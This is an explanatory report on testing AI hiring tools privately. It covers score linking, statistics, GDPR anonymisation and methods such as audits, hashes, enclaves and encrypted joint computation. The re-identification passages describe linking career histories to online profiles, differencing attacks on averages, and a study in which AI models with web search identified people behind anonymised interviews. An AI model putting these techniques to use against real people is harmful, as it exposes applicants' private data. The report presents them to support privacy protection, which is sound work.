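Sometimes no model has been run on both tests. The chain may be unable to send CVs to a hosted model, and the vendor of a local tool may not have run it on the public benchmark. Exam boards have a similar problem when two groups of pupils sit different papers. They often put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both papers to find out whether one group is stronger or one paper is harder.

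A simple version uses the Rasch model, which gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The difference θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose a local tool gets 70% of the anchor items right and 60% of the private ones. Its log-odds are ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 and ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so the private items are harder than the anchors by 0.44. A hosted model gets 80% of the anchors right, so its log-odds on them are 1.39. The chain therefore gives predicted log-odds of 1.39 − 0.44 = 0.95 on the private items, or about 72% correct, without any CVs being sent to the hosted model.

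The calculation treats all items in a set as equally difficult, which a full analysis would not. It also assumes that the same items are hard for all models. EHR-Bench's person–job fit results suggest this may not hold, because models with higher public scores often had lower private scores, and no single shift in difficulty can produce that reversal. The chain couldn't detect this problem with only one local tool, so it should fit the link on several local models and check how well the link predicts the score of a model left out of the fit.

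Confidentiality limits the choice of anchors. An employer can run its tools on public items internally, but it can't put real CVs into a public benchmark. The anchors will therefore be public or invented items, which may be easier than the private ones and may already be in a model's training data. Estimating each item's difficulty also requires per-item outputs. EHR-Bench reports its private results as averages, so outsiders can't use this method to link them to public scores.

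*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale using only their average scores, because results for single questions are often unavailable. This would suit employers that can share only aggregates. However, if someone splits one benchmark into two similar halves, the method in effect counts it twice. An employer that reported 20 vacancies as 20 separate benchmarks would give its own data far too much weight.

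### A procedure for the chain's three tools

The supermarket chain's three ranking tools are too few to test whether private and public scores agree, since three tools would fall in the same order on both tests by chance one time in six. The chain should add at least seven other models that it can run on its own servers, ranging from weak to strong and including several about as good as the tools it may buy. Before looking at any scores, it should choose the public tasks that most resemble its own. WorkRB's two candidate tasks are the obvious choice, because both rank profiles of people.

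The chain then runs two baselines, a random order and a word-matching method, on both the public and private data. These help in comparing score levels. In EHR-Bench's task of ranking jobs for a candidate, a random order scores 37 on the public lists. It would score about 49 on the private ones if each had six jobs, the average, and one correct answer. The best of the five models tested on both scored 96 in public and 63 in private. It therefore covered 94% of the distance from random to perfect in public but only about 28% in private, a larger difference than the raw scores show.

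The rank correlation should exclude the baselines, because a method that comes last in both rankings raises it. For EHR-Bench's person–job fit, adding two such methods to the five models would raise the correlation from 0.00 to 0.64. For the same reason, rankings appear to agree more when the models span a wide range than when they span a narrow one. Perlitz and colleagues therefore advise reporting agreement for groups of different sizes. For each task, the chain could report one correlation for all ten models and another for the five best before calculating any average.

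The chain also needs to know which differences are larger than chance would produce. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. A bootstrap is simple enough for most teams. The chain draws 16 times at random from its 16 final vacancies, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between two tools on that draw. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Suppose one tool leads by 4 points on average and the lead varies between vacancies with a standard deviation of 12. The interval will run from roughly −2 to 10, so the chain can't tell which tool is better, even though it has about a thousand applications.

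Resampling applicants one by one would make the interval too narrow, because people who applied for the same job are not independent. Vacancies that share applicants should also stay together. Yang and colleagues grouped records that involved the same person or job. On candidate similarity, Kimi-K3 led Claude-opus-5 by 7.2 points over 811 records, but the interval ran from a 13-point lead for Kimi-K3 to an 8-point lead for Claude-opus-5. The chain should resample queries in the same way on the public benchmark. It should count two tools as being in the same order on both tests only if both intervals exclude zero, and call other pairs undecided.

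If the tools that do best on the private task consistently rank near the top of the public benchmark, the chain can use that benchmark to decide which new products to test privately. It should still test a product before buying it, because the public and private results could disagree on a new model even if they agreed on the previous ten.

The chain needs to repeat the comparison when a vendor changes its model or the public benchmark changes its tasks. By then it will have deleted its old applications and will have to build a new test set. If it runs the same two or three unchanged, downloadable models on the old set before deleting it and later on the new set, it can estimate how much harder or easier the new set is. If a tool gains five points and the unchanged models also gain five, the tool has probably not improved.

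## Deciding what can be published

The supermarket chain now has a test set, scores for three tools and a record of the test conditions. Before publishing any of this, it has to work out which parts are personal data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so anyone may copy and reuse them. Posting personal data online discloses them to everyone, and an employer would struggle to show that this is necessary to compare software.

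### One file, two legal answers

Whether a file is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent some of the comments to the audit firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Some shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them that comments would go to Deloitte.

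The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying people. But the court rejected the SRB's argument that it had no duty to mention Deloitte if Deloitte could not identify anyone. The duty to inform people arises when the controller collects the data, so it depends on whether the data are personal for the controller at that time. The court sent the case back to the lower court.

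If the chain gives coded applications to a university, the file may therefore be anonymous for the university, but the chain must still tell applicants who will receive it. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR.

The court also held that a personal opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it. A recruiter's comment on a CV is therefore information about the recruiter as well as the applicant, and anyone who publishes it has to protect both people.

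### When anyone can download the file

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation call for assessing a file from the point of view of everyone meant to receive it and others who might realistically obtain it. For a file on a secure server, that could be a few analysts, but for a public download it includes the applicants' colleagues and neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the consultation ran until 30 October, so the final text may differ.

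The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice for every person in the file, though it does not have to be zero. If the risk is too high for even one of the chain's 1,200 applicants, the chain has to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles that record separately. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident.

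Having the university publish the file would not avoid the problem. If the university is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and a later recipient might be able to identify someone, the EDPB would treat the data as personal for that transfer. The data would indirectly become personal for the university too, even if it could not identify anyone itself.

The draft has three tests, and a file that passes all of them can count as anonymous:

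- **No record isolation.** No combination of details in the file is unique to one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record with other data about the same person.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the file to learn something specific about a person that could affect them and that general knowledge would not reveal.

A file that fails a test may still be anonymous, but the company must investigate further. To apply the third test, the company can produce the release twice, with and without one person's record. If a reader could draw the same conclusion about that person from both versions, the conclusion does not depend on their data.

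A company needs a wider safety margin for a file it publishes than for one it keeps internal. It can check an internal file again when re-identification methods improve, but it can't recall copies that strangers have downloaded. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the cost of running these methods and of gathering the information they need.

### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. This package is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data would not necessarily have counted as personal under the proposal even if someone could use them to identify an individual.

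The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion, quoted by the IAPP, that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had dropped the new definition from its draft by February 2026. It kept the existing one in the negotiating position it announced on 21 October in its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

The Council has also proposed a new Article 29a. According to a Council of the EU document, Article 29a would move some of the GDPR's explanatory text on identifiability into the binding articles. It would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

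None of this is law. White reported on 22 October that final negotiations could start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position, and Parliament does not appear to have done so by early December. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments concerning the GDPR and the EU's ePrivacy rules, so the text could still change. A company deciding now should use the current definition. The Commission's version would in any case have mainly helped recipients who cannot identify anyone, rather than an employer that publishes its own applicants' records.

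### Why career histories identify people

Suppose the chain wants to publish appraisal ratings for eight employees, with their names replaced by letters, so that others can test a tool that drafts appraisals.

| Employee | Job title | Shop | Start year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cashier | North | 2021 | 2 |
| B | Cashier | North | 2021 | 2 |
| C | Cashier | North | 2023 | 4 |
| D | Cashier | South | 2021 | 3 |
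| E | Baker | North | 2021 | 5 |
| F | Baker | South | 2021 | 3 |
| G | Baker | South | 2023 | 1 |
| H | Baker | North | 2023 | 4 |

At least three people share each job title, each shop and each start year. But six of the eight people have a unique combination of the three, so a customer who knows that the South shop's newer baker started in 2023 can see that baker's rating of 1. Removing any one of the three columns still leaves one person unique: D without the start years, C without the shops, and G without the job titles. A and B have the same combination and the same rating, so anyone who knows either person's job title, shop and start year can learn their rating.

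If these eight were a random sample from a much larger staff, a reader could not be sure that the baker they know is in the table. Career histories offer less of this protection because they contain many details. Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026) released 355,315 career histories in *JobHop v2*, with an average of 5.6 jobs each. Suppose one person in 1,000 shares your first occupation and the quarter in which you started it, and the same is true of your second. If the two were independent, one person in a million would share both, and a dataset of that size would contain, on average, about 0.36 such people besides you. Real careers overlap more because one job often leads to another, as when trainee nurses become nurses, but most people have further jobs that narrow the search.

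A unique history still has to be linked to a name, and professional networking sites make that easier. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) demonstrated this with supposedly de-identified data on online courses. The researchers paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiter search, looked for students who had listed their course certificates, and identified three with an estimated confidence of 90–95%. The data also showed courses the students had failed, which people rarely put on a profile. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023) found that a person's listed skills can also identify them.

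Many CVs are already online in full. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes 168 CVs and cover letters in a dataset collected from the web, all belonging to people the researchers could find online. Of these, 112 included a physical address. The researchers call the count a lower bound. Someone could try to identify the people in an employer's coded records by matching the records against documents like these.

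AI agents can now do the searching needed to identify people from interviews with names removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 invented interviews about using AI at work, each based on public information about a real person. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked AI models to identify the person behind each interview. The five best set-ups, all with web search, identified the person in 47–48% of the interviews. Two of the five used models that anyone can download. Three downloadable models identified 15–28% without search, from what they had learned in training.

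Masking the names of organisations, places and other entities often failed to prevent re-identification. In a sample of interviews that could be re-identified before masking, 85.3% could still be re-identified by at least one model afterwards. Adding false details halved the average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The models' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. For the six strongest set-ups with search, 89–97% of the names given with high confidence were correct.

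These rates are probably too high for ordinary applicants, because Wen and Li chose people who had discussed their identity and work publicly on Reddit. In 1,250 real, anonymised interviews that Anthropic had released, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is a lower bound, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers. But 3.4% of the chain's 1,200 applicants would be about 41 people, far more than the draft guidelines would allow.

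### Code, outputs, scores and documentation

The chain's real CVs and labels are therefore the hardest part to publish, and the task code is the easiest, as long as it contains no real examples. Deleting real examples from the latest version may not be enough, because code repositories keep earlier versions. It is safer to publish a copy of the cleaned code without its history.

Per-item outputs can reveal private information about applicants even when they contain only codes and numbers. Suppose the chain publishes the scores that ten downloadable models gave each applicant, along with the recruiters' yes or no. Someone who has an applicant's CV and the job advertisement can run the same models, look for a row with similar scores, and read the recruiters' decision. The chain's edits to the CVs would make the match less exact but might not prevent it. Written outputs are riskier, because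 a model that explains its score will often repeat parts of the CV.

Aggregate scores can reveal an individual's score when two groups differ by one person. If ten people average 70, their scores add up to 700. If the same group without one person averages 71, the other nine scores add up to 639, so that person scored 61. An evaluator could accidentally let readers make this calculation if an applicant objects after the chain has published an average and the chain then publishes a new one without that person.

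Two reports can also reveal information about individuals when combined. In an EDPB example, a company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report lists six engineers, five of whom are in a team with a total salary of €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, if one report shows that a tool advanced 240 of 1,200 applicants, and another shows that it advanced 240 of the 1,194 applicants under 60, a reader of both can work out that it rejected all six applicants aged 60 or over.

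Rounding offers only limited protection. If the averages of 70 and 71 are rounded to whole numbers, the missing person's score could be anywhere from about 52 to 70, so readers can still tell that the person did not do well. Evaluators can also set a minimum group size, but they need to apply it to groups that readers can work out by subtraction as well as to those in the table.

A stronger method, differential privacy, adds random noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the result. For an average of n scores between 0 and 100, the typical noise is

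noise = 100 / (n × ε)

where ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value means more noise. With ε = 1, the noise is 10 points for ten people but only 0.08 for 1,200. Ranking scores are harder to protect. One applicant can change the average precision for a vacancy by almost its full range if that vacancy has only one suitable candidate. With 16 vacancies, that could move the overall score by about 6 points, so the noise would hide most differences between tools.

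Documentation should describe how the chain chose and labelled the data. The EDPB expects companies to keep a record of how they anonymised data and tested the result. The public version can be shorter. The chain could say that it shifted the dates in each CV without revealing by how much, and define a "yes" label without publishing recruiters' notes on particular people.

### Releases that remain possible

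If a company cannot publish its records, the safest alternative is to publish tasks built from occupation lists and job advertisements, like most of the tasks in WorkRB. An advertisement can still name a recruiter or describe a job that only one person has held, but editors can usually remove these details. Tasks of this kind test whether a model understands jobs and skills, but provide little evidence of how it judges applicants.

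Donated CVs come from people who agreed to their use. AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”* reports that 1,100 people donated anonymised CVs to FINDHR, a research project on discrimination in hiring software. Donors' consent is more likely to be valid than employees', but donors may differ from a company's applicants, and their CVs come without hiring decisions. If a project published the CVs themselves, it could not retrieve copies after a donor withdrew consent.

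FINDHR used the donated CVs to create artificial ones. According to *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025), these follow the distributions in the donated data and have no names or photos. The project has another collection of artificial job offers and CVs, *Synthetic data for recruitment* (Iommi, 2025), which users must log in to access.

Synthetic records are not automatically anonymous. The EDPB points out that someone who already knows part of a person's record may be able to use synthetic data to infer the rest. For example, a generator trained on real CVs might reproduce a career so unusual that it identifies the person. The company should compare synthetic records with the closest real ones and remove near copies. Using synthetic records also makes the test less realistic, and models have scored much higher on some constructed items than on real ones.

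Filtered real records keep more of that realism. VDAB, the Flemish public employment service, masked identifying details and rare terms in about 440,000 CVs for JobHop v2. Johary and colleagues processed the text on their own machines, coded the occupations, removed locations, rounded dates to quarters and reduced education to five levels. They say no personally identifiable information remains, but the draft guidelines would also require them to consider whether anyone could match the job sequences with online profiles.

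Other researchers have released less. *Career Path Prediction using Resume Representation Learning and Skill-based Matching* (2023) used 2,164 public career histories in which placeholders replace the employer and the city. *CareerBERT* (2025) briefly describes its test CVs instead of publishing them in full, partly because the full text could have identified people. The descriptions show what made each CV difficult, but readers can't use them to rerun the test.

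Filtering also changes who is in the test. A common rule is to publish a record only if at least k people share its combination of details. With k = 2, only A and B would remain from the table of eight employees. In a larger dataset, the rule would tend to remove career changers, migrants with foreign qualifications and people in rare jobs, whom a hiring tool may handle worst.

Controlled access lets approved people use the real records without publishing them. Fewer people can then identify someone, but the records may still be personal data. The EDPB describes a research institute that restricts access and still plans for mistakes, hackers and demands from the authorities. Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing special category data, even with approval.

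| Release | Privacy risk | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation lists and job advertisements | Low, apart from named contacts and unusual posts | Evidence on how a tool judges people |
| Donated CVs | Donors may be identifiable, and nobody can recall copies | A typical group of applicants; hiring outcomes |
| Synthetic records | Low if people invent them from scratch; higher if a generator copies rare careers | Realism and often difficulty |
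| Filtered real records | Matching with online profiles | Unusual careers and useful context |
| Controlled access | Misuse by approved users, and leaks | The chance for anyone to repeat the test |

### A release decision for the store-manager test

Suppose the chain wants other retailers to benefit from its comparison of three ranking tools. It first considers whether to publish the 1,200 edited CVs. The shifted dates hide when someone worked, but not how long each job lasted. Someone whose last three jobs lasted 17, 42 and 9 months is easy to look for on a networking site. If each job could have any of 60 equally likely lengths, three jobs alone would give 216,000 possible patterns.

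The chain could round the lengths to whole years, but the job titles would still narrow the search, and the tools need the lengths to judge experience. It decides not to publish any real CVs, so staff invent ten store-manager vacancies with 20 applicants each, and the two recruiters label them. The chain publishes five of the vacancies, chosen at random, and keeps the rest to check later whether models have learned the public ones. Before publishing, someone searches the web for the most unusual careers among the invented applicants, in case a colleague has described a real person from memory.

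| What | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Publish 100 invented applications with labels | The real CVs are too easy to match with online profiles |
| Task code | Publish a fresh copy with invented examples | Earlier versions may contain real text |
| Per-item outputs | Publish only those for the 100 invented applications | Outputs for real applicants could reveal the recruiters' verdicts |
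| Aggregate scores | Publish each tool's average over the 16 real vacancies, in whole numbers, with its margin of error and the random score | Scores for single vacancies would describe small groups |
| Documentation | Publish the label definition, pool sizes, edits to the CVs and test conditions | Readers need these to interpret the scores; recruiters' notes stay private |

The chain also wants to report how often each tool advanced women and men. It reports these rates only for all vacancies combined, where both groups have several hundred applicants, and leaves out the rates by age because very few applicants were over 60. It checks whether its vendor contracts allow it to publish the scores. If they don't, it can ask for permission or call the products A, B and C, although hiding the names would leave other retailers knowing little about which product to buy.

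Anyone can use the published package to run a new tool on the invented applications, but not to verify that the best tool scored 52 on the real ones. If a university wants to check that figure, the chain has to arrange access before it deletes the CVs.

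## Letting outsiders check a private evaluation

The supermarket chain has published a score of 52 for its best ranking tool, and a university wants to check it. The university would need to know that

- the chain tested the version of the tool it named;
- it fixed the vacancies, CVs and labels before it saw any scores;
- it calculated the score correctly;
- the CVs and labels represent its real applicants.

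No single method proves all four. Some methods hide the CVs so well that an outsider can't judge whether they are real.

### An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement

The simplest method is to show an outsider the material and have them promise to keep it secret. The best-documented case in hiring is old. In summer 2020 a team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a start-up whose clients asked job applicants to play online games. Its models recommended or rejected applicants based on how they played. The company said that every model had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for sex and race before a client used it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, explain how the team checked this claim:

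1. The university and pymetrics signed a contract on the scope. The team had to keep source code, data and internal manuals secret, but could publish everything else, including bad results, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems.
2. The company paid the university through a research grant, in full, before it saw the findings.
3. It put eight of the files its data scientists use to build models on a virtual machine, and the team worked only there. One file was a blank template and seven came from client projects, but only one of those included its data.
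4. The team ran its tests without telling pymetrics in advance what they would be.

The code calculated the ratios correctly and did not use race or sex as an input. The team also fed the software manipulated client data but could not get a biased model past the test. However, it found that the software let employees upload a model without testing it. The company relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the team considered reasonable.

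The team concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits. It assumed that the code it received was the code pymetrics used, although it also watched an employee build and release a model. It could not directly check whether the people in the test data resembled real applicants. The company typically tested each model on more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each group, rather than on applicants for the job.

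### What real applications showed

Another group of researchers later obtained the real applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Of the 772 individual positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

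The 2020 audit could still be right, because it covered how pymetrics tested models before release, not its yearly checks on real applicants. A model can pass when tested on a balanced group of past players and still have a low ratio among the people who apply for a particular job. The data on real applicants are also incomplete, since about 60% of them did not state their race.

The researchers' contract with pymetrics is a useful model for an employer. It required them to encrypt the data, log who had access, avoid identifying anyone, pass nothing on and delete everything within 24 hours of the contract's end. The company could review a paper for 30 days but could demand only the removal of confidential information. But either side could end the contract with 30 days' notice, after which the researchers would have had to stop using the data. The company could therefore have stopped the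 study if it had disliked the early results.

The deletion rule also has a cost, because nobody can now ask the researchers for the data to repeat their analysis.

### Publishing a hash before the test

An auditor who arrives after a test cannot tell whether the company replaced some items after seeing the scores. A hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file, can help. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one letter of the file produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. The code does not reveal the file's contents, so a company can publish it while keeping the file private.

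The chain could do this for its 16 final vacancies:

1. It puts each vacancy's job description, CVs and labels in one file and adds a long secret random number.
2. It publishes the 16 hashes with the date, then runs the tools.
3. It publishes a hash of the list of scores for each vacancy, again with a random number, along with the overall average.
4. An auditor chooses four vacancies at random. The chain shows the auditor those four files and the list of scores.
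5. The auditor recalculates the hashes, runs the tool on the four vacancies and compares the results with the list.

The random number prevents people from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if a file held only ten yes-or-no labels, anyone could hash all 1,024 possible combinations and see which one matched.

Suppose the chain had falsified the scores for four of the 16 vacancies. The chance that the auditor would choose at least one of them is

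1 − (12/16 × 11/15 × 10/14 × 9/13) = 0.73

Checking eight vacancies would raise it to 96%. The auditor has to choose which vacancies to check after the chain has published the hashes. Otherwise, the chain could falsify only those it knows the auditor won't check.

Hashes don't stop a company from preparing five test sets, publishing hashes for all of them and later mentioning only the one that gave the result it wanted. Registering a single test plan with an outside body would make this harder. The GDPR also limits how long the chain can keep the CVs. Once it deletes them, nobody can check the hashes, so the audit has to happen before then. If an applicant objects after publication, the chain must remove that person's CV and publish a new hash for the vacancy with an explanation.

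### Sending the model to the data

In federated evaluation, each organisation keeps its own records and runs the same model on them. MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, describes a process in which a fully trained model passes from site to site and the organisers then combine the results. Its platform for this, MedPerf, was developed for medicine, where hospitals have similar problems sharing patient records.

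On MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, a benchmark committee defines the task and packages the software for preparing the data and calculating the scores. Each hospital prepares its own data with that software and registers the dataset without uploading it. Developers register their models, and the hospitals run them locally and share only the scores. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, report that a competition on outlining brain tumours in scans used the platform to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Users complained about thin documentation and poor error messages. The organisers also had too little information about the datasets and had to check by hand which models suited which data.

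Retailers could do the same with store-manager applications, using a task written for WorkRB. Each retailer would run the tool on its own applicants and return an average score, a random score and the number of vacancies. No employer or HR software firm appears to have published such a benchmark by early December 2026.

The software would probably be easier to share than the labels. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that MedPerf relies on preparation software written for each benchmark and has no complete way to map one site's data formats and terms to another's. In hiring, one retailer may label anyone with three years' experience "suitable", while another uses that label only for people it interviewed. The same tool could then score 60 at one company and 35 at the other only because their labels differ. The retailers would need to agree on a labelling guide and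 have recruiters at each company apply it to some of the same invented CVs.

The coordinator also has to trust each site, because a company could leave out awkward vacancies or return an invented score. Comparing many sites reduces the effect of one false score but doesn't reveal it. The vendor also has to give its model to customers, who might copy it. If the vendor offers its model only over the internet, the CVs have to go to the vendor, and the method loses its main advantage.

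### Secure computing environments

A secure environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It lets a vendor and an employer test a model without showing each other the model or the CVs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's cloud:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running.
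2. The model's owner and the auditor check that statement. One then encrypts the model for the enclave, and the other encrypts the test data and scoring code.
3. The enclave decrypts everything internally, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. It signs a record linking the result to hashes of the model, the data and the code, and publishes the record in a log.

Users can later check that they are using the same model. This is the strongest available evidence of which version a company tested, and it also shows that the published code produced the score.

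The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary server with a graphics chip. A test of a million tokens would take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version, so auditing it only approximates an audit of the full model. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with graphics chips to reduce the cost to perhaps five times the normal price.

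In August 2026 Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that runs in such an environment (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). It is meant for patient data, and there does not appear to be an equivalent for job applications.

Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, and a single security flaw could expose the CVs, so an employer should still treat the cloud company as a processor and sign the usual contract. The signed record also can't show whether the data are any good. If the chain encrypted 1,000 invented CVs and called them real, the enclave would still produce a valid signature.

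### Calculating group totals together

Joint computation is useful when one party has a tool's outputs and another knows which groups people belong to. The closest recent example in HR is *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes how LinkedIn tests its ranking systems for racial bias in the United States. A fairness team estimates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups, mainly from surname and location. A product team has the ranking systems' scores and outcomes, and neither team sees the other's data about individuals.

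1. The fairness team encrypts the member numbers and the probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team encrypts the member numbers a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. It also sends its own member numbers and results in encrypted form. The fairness team adds its own layer of encryption to those numbers.
4. The same person now has the same doubly encrypted number in both files, so the fairness team can match the rows. It then deletes the numbers.
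5. The fairness team decrypts the probabilities, which it can no longer connect to names, and uses them to add up the results while those are still encrypted.
6. The product team decrypts only the totals.

The last steps work because the encryption method allows addition without decryption. For each group, the teams calculate

group average = sum of (pᵢ × yᵢ) / sum of pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to the group and yᵢ is that person's result. Suppose three people have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the tool advanced the first and the last. The group's estimated selection rate is (0.9 + 0.1) / 1.5, or 67%.

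The encrypted calculation was correct to within 0.0003 on invented data with known answers. LinkedIn then tested two live systems and found no statistically significant racial differences. But the tests relied on estimates of members' racial groups, which can hide real gaps, and they left out members outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws. In one test, every group's ranking quality was more than 20% below the average for the system's full test data, which suggests that the people included were not typical.

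Both teams work for LinkedIn, so this was not an outside check. A vendor and an employer could use the same steps, but it would take a lot of work. Osoba and colleagues say testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one party. In Europe, an employer would probably have to use survey data instead of estimates, and Article 4a's ban on sharing might apply even if the vendor could not decrypt the data.

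### Who has a legal right to look

All these methods depend on the company's cooperation. Some outsiders can demand access, but a right to see documents about a test is different from a right to see the records used in it. Someone with only the documents can see that the chain used 16 vacancies in its test and how it defined a suitable applicant, but they would need the CVs to check whether the recruiters applied that definition properly.

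**AI regulators** will have both rights for high-risk systems. Article 74 of the AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires. They can demand source code only if it is necessary and the other material has not been enough. Under Article 78 they must protect trade secrets and personal data, request only what they strictly need and delete it afterwards. The chain's comparison of three tools is not the vendor's own test, so a regulator would have to use its more general powers to demand information to see it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation and ask for a technical test if the documents are not enough.

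**Data-protection authorities** can already demand any personal data and information they need, and can enter a company's premises. Their staff are bound by professional secrecy. They would check whether the chain used the CVs lawfully, but would have little reason to verify the tool's score of 52.

**Works councils** have rights that vary by country. In Germany, the employer must inform the works council about planned AI systems and provide the documents it needs for its work. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats hiring an expert as necessary, and the employer pays. In companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote, the employer must also show the council the application documents before hiring someone. That right is meant to let the council judge the hiring decision, and it does not clearly extend to a test set of old applications.

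The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 2(11) allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better. A works agreement could therefore give an expert access to a sample of pseudonymised test records, as long as that access complies with the GDPR.

**Platform workers' representatives** have more specific rights under Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery platforms, must give representatives detailed information about their automated monitoring and decision systems. At least every two years, they must also involve representatives in evaluating how the systems' decisions affect workers, including whether workers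 are treated equally, and must send the representatives information about the evaluation. Representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

These are mainly rights to information and consultation. The directive does not give representatives a general right to copy other workers' records. It also does not cover the supermarket chain's ordinary employees. A country that missed the deadline may not yet have the necessary rules.

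Under the GDPR, an applicant can ask the chain for their own data, including the score a tool gave them, if the chain can still find their record. Researchers have no comparable right to study hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that US legislators consider one, and point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data. In US lawsuits, a court can order one side to disclose information to the other.

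### Do company-funded audits reassure too much?

A company that pays for an audit and negotiates its scope can leave out the questions it least wants answered, then advertise the result. The pymetrics audit partly supports this objection. The auditors agreed not to question the 0.8 threshold or test combinations of race and sex, and they did not examine whether the games predicted job performance. Bommasani and colleagues later found that 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with a significant impact ratio below 0.8 for them. A client who had read only that pymetrics "passed" would not have known that the auditors had not tested results for Black women as a separate group.

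Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits alone will not produce accountability, and calls for specific standards with regulatory oversight. New York's experience suggests that even legally required audits can be weak.

Wilson and colleagues considered working without pay but worried that this would limit auditing to people who could afford it, so they published the terms instead. Wilson's web page *Algorithm Audits* has the contract, the budget, a non-compete agreement that Wilson signed and a lightly redacted report, so critics can see what the team left out. Without the company's cooperation, outsiders would probably have seen neither the code nor the data. The later study also depended on data that pymetrics chose to share, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

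Such audits therefore seem better than none, but a buyer should read what an audit excluded before reading its conclusion. Payment is probably less of a problem than control over the sample. If a company chooses which vacancies an auditor sees, even an unpaid auditor who is free to publish everything can miss the worst ones.

### A check of the chain's score

The university could combine several methods. If the chain published hashes before running the tools and still has the CVs, a researcher could sign a confidentiality agreement, come to the chain's office and rerun the winning tool on four vacancies chosen at random. Two outside recruiters could label some of the same CVs without seeing the original labels.

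The researcher then draws 50 applications at random from the chain's original hiring records for the 20 vacancies. An employee uses the separate key to show that each one is either in the test set or was left out because the applicant objected. If the chain had secretly left out 5% of applications, the chance of finding at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. None of the encrypted methods can replace this step, because someone has to compare the test set with the records it came from.

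If the university acts as a separate controller, it needs its own legal basis before the visit. The chain also has to tell applicants about the check before the visit, and it should keep ethnicity and health data out of the check.

| Method | Who sees what | What it can prove | Cost | Main legal obstacle |
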